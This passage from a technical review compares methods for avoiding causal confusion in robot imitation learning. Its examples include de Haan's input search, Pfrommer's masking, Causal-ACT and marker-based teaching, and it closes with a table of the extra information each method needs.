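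The Atari games were harder because their input is an image. De Haan and colleagues displayed the previous action on it as a symbol. They trained a second network to compress each image into 30 or 50 numbers, each meant to capture a separate feature. The compression alone reduced performance somewhat. In Pong and UpNDown, the search with rewards found policies that performed as well as the policy without the symbol when both used compressed images. In Enduro, it clearly improved on the confused policy. Expert queries were ineffective in all three games. De Haan and colleagues suggest that agreement with the expert is an imperfect substitute for reward.

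De Haan and colleagues randomly rotated the three MountainCar inputs to measure how much performance falls when a single input mixes causes with nuisance variables. The average reward fell from −137 to −145 when they searched with rewards and from −140 to −165 when they used expert queries.

To give the search a better starting point, de Haan and colleagues also fitted a probability distribution over subsets of inputs, using the demonstrations alone. It favoured small subsets that predicted the expert's actions well. This helped only in the early episodes of MountainCar and made no difference in Hopper. They credit most of their method's success to the interventions, so the recorded data contributed little to the choice of inputs.

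### Random starting states

Pfrommer and colleagues' method uses random starting states to decide which variables to mask, and it needs no rewards or expert queries. Each test uses one pair of values per run, so the records are independent. A test on 1,000 runs takes milliseconds.

The method was tested on two simulated tasks with camera images. In CartPole, the expert balances a pole on a cart, and a square in the corner of the image changes colour with the previous action. In Reacher, the expert moves a two-jointed arm to a target, and the position of a red dot shows the previous action.

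For CartPole, a network compressed the image into three numbers. Two described the cart and the pole, and the third described the colour of the square. The tests showed almost no dependence between the third number and the starting state, so the method removed that number. In both CartPole and Reacher, the resulting policy did much better than ordinary cloning. In CartPole, it came close to a policy trained on images in which Pfrommer and colleagues had covered the square by hand. A gap remained in Reacher, and they attribute it to imperfect separation of the features.

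These tasks suit the method well because the nuisance variable shows the previous action, and no action precedes the start of a run. Besides images, the method requires someone to set the starting state and record its true variables, such as the angle of the pole. The compression network also needs additional runs from a random policy.

### Removing the distracting cubes

Chen and colleagues applied de Haan's search to a more complex policy, the Action Chunking Transformer (ACT), and called the combination Causal-ACT. ACT predicts 100 movements at a time from a camera image. They tested Causal-ACT on their cube-passing task, without the six irrelevant cubes that stood in the same places in every demonstration.

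| Policy | Successful transfers without the irrelevant cubes |
|---|---|
| ACT | 23% |
| Causal-ACT | 82% |
| Causal-ACT with a random subset of image features | 48% |
| Causal-ACT with all image features | 2% |
| ACT trained with one to six irrelevant cubes, in varied colours and positions | 91% |

When cubes irrelevant to the task were present, ACT succeeded in 89% of runs and Causal-ACT in 96%. ACT had therefore learned to rely on those cubes.

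It is less clear that Causal-ACT found the causes of the expert's actions. Using a random subset of features raised the success rate from 23% to 48%, more than two fifths of the total improvement. This part must come from using fewer features or from Chen and colleagues' training the network with random subsets. The search produced the rest, but it had only 50 runs to choose among 153,600 image features. Fifty rewards cannot determine so many weights, so the search may have found a subset that happened to work well.

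The result also depends on whether the irrelevant cubes were present during those 50 runs. If they were, relying on them did no harm, so the rewards provided little evidence for ignoring them. If they were absent, the search used information about the test conditions that ordinary ACT did not have.

The network had a 2% success rate with all features, but it had trained on random subsets of about half of them and had almost never received all of them together. Chen and colleagues suggest this as one of two possible reasons for the low rate, which therefore does not show that the additional features are harmful.

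Varying the irrelevant cubes during training gave a success rate of 91%, compared with 82% for Causal-ACT, but three training runs per method are too few to establish a difference. Varying the cubes also required new demonstrations. With less variation, where every scene contained six irrelevant cubes and only their colours and positions changed, the success rate was 34%.

### Current robot policies

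Newer robot policies have the same weakness. Many are vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *What Matters, When?* (2026) describes their robustness to irrelevant visual content as unresolved, even after extensive pretraining.

*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports two failures of this kind. When packing a fast-food order, the policies relied on superficial visual cues to track which steps were complete, and sometimes acted as if unfinished steps were done. In cluttered scenes without familiar positions to guide them, policies instructed to pick up rubbish grasped other conspicuous objects, such as a computer mouse.

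*CofactVLA* (2026) tests π0.5, a vision-language-action model, on a real robot. The model completed a task on the usual background but failed on a chequered one it had not seen, and it had trouble finding its target among colourful objects. The paper's own method, which suppresses dominant visual cues so that the instruction has more influence, completed the task on the chequered background. These are individual examples, so they don't show how often such failures occur.

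Failures like the bookshelf robot's, which the white background caused, are hard to diagnose. According to *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, one method trained classifiers to distinguish failed runs from successful ones. It identified the stacked book, which was present in the failed runs, as the cause instead of the white background. Changing the balance of the demonstrations fixed the problem without removing any inputs.

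People can also tell the robot what matters. In *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025), the teacher attaches markers to the relevant objects and explains the task in words during the demonstrations. If a bowl always stands next to the cup, the robot can learn from the marker to reach for the cup rather than for the place beside the bowl. The robot no longer needs the markers after training. When users had the same amount of time to give demonstrations, robots trained this way performed better than those trained with other methods.

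### Causal selection or extra information

All the methods for finding causes or avoiding causal confusion, except ordinary PC and FCI, use something that a single passive recording does not contain.

| Method | What it needs besides one recording |
|---|---|
| ICP | at least two training domains |
| Search by de Haan and colleagues, with rewards | tens of runs or more, each with a total reward |
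| Search by de Haan and colleagues, with queries | runs of the policies and an expert who answers questions |
| Masking by Pfrommer and colleagues | demonstrations from random starting states, with the true state recorded |
| Causal-ACT | 50 runs with rewards |
| Varied irrelevant cubes | new demonstrations in varied scenes |
| Markers and explanations used by Dai and colleagues | a teacher who points out the relevant objects |

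Removing the right variable can help without any extra data, as leaving out the previous action did in the experiments of de Haan and colleagues and covering the square did in CartPole. But in both experiments, the researchers had added the nuisance variable themselves, so they knew what to remove. They used the extra data to find that variable automatically.

The same kind of information can also prevent causal confusion without selecting inputs. De Haan and colleagues tested generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which runs the policy and trains it until its behaviour is hard to distinguish from the expert's. In Hopper, GAIL learned equally well whether or not its inputs included the previous action, but it needed about 1,500 episodes to match the policies that the search found in tens of episodes.

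DAgger, which repeatedly queries the expert for what to do in the situations the policy reaches, also worked with enough queries. It needed hundreds in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper to match the search that used expert queries. The advantage of causal selection in these two tasks was therefore that it needed much less extra information, because the search only had to select which of a few inputs to keep, while GAIL and DAgger had to correct the whole policy.

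This advantage depends on having a short list of inputs that each represent one thing. Causal-ACT had no such list for its search over 153,600 features, and more varied demonstrations worked about as well. FOCUS did improve returns using one fixed dataset, but it selected inputs for a world model rather than for the policy.
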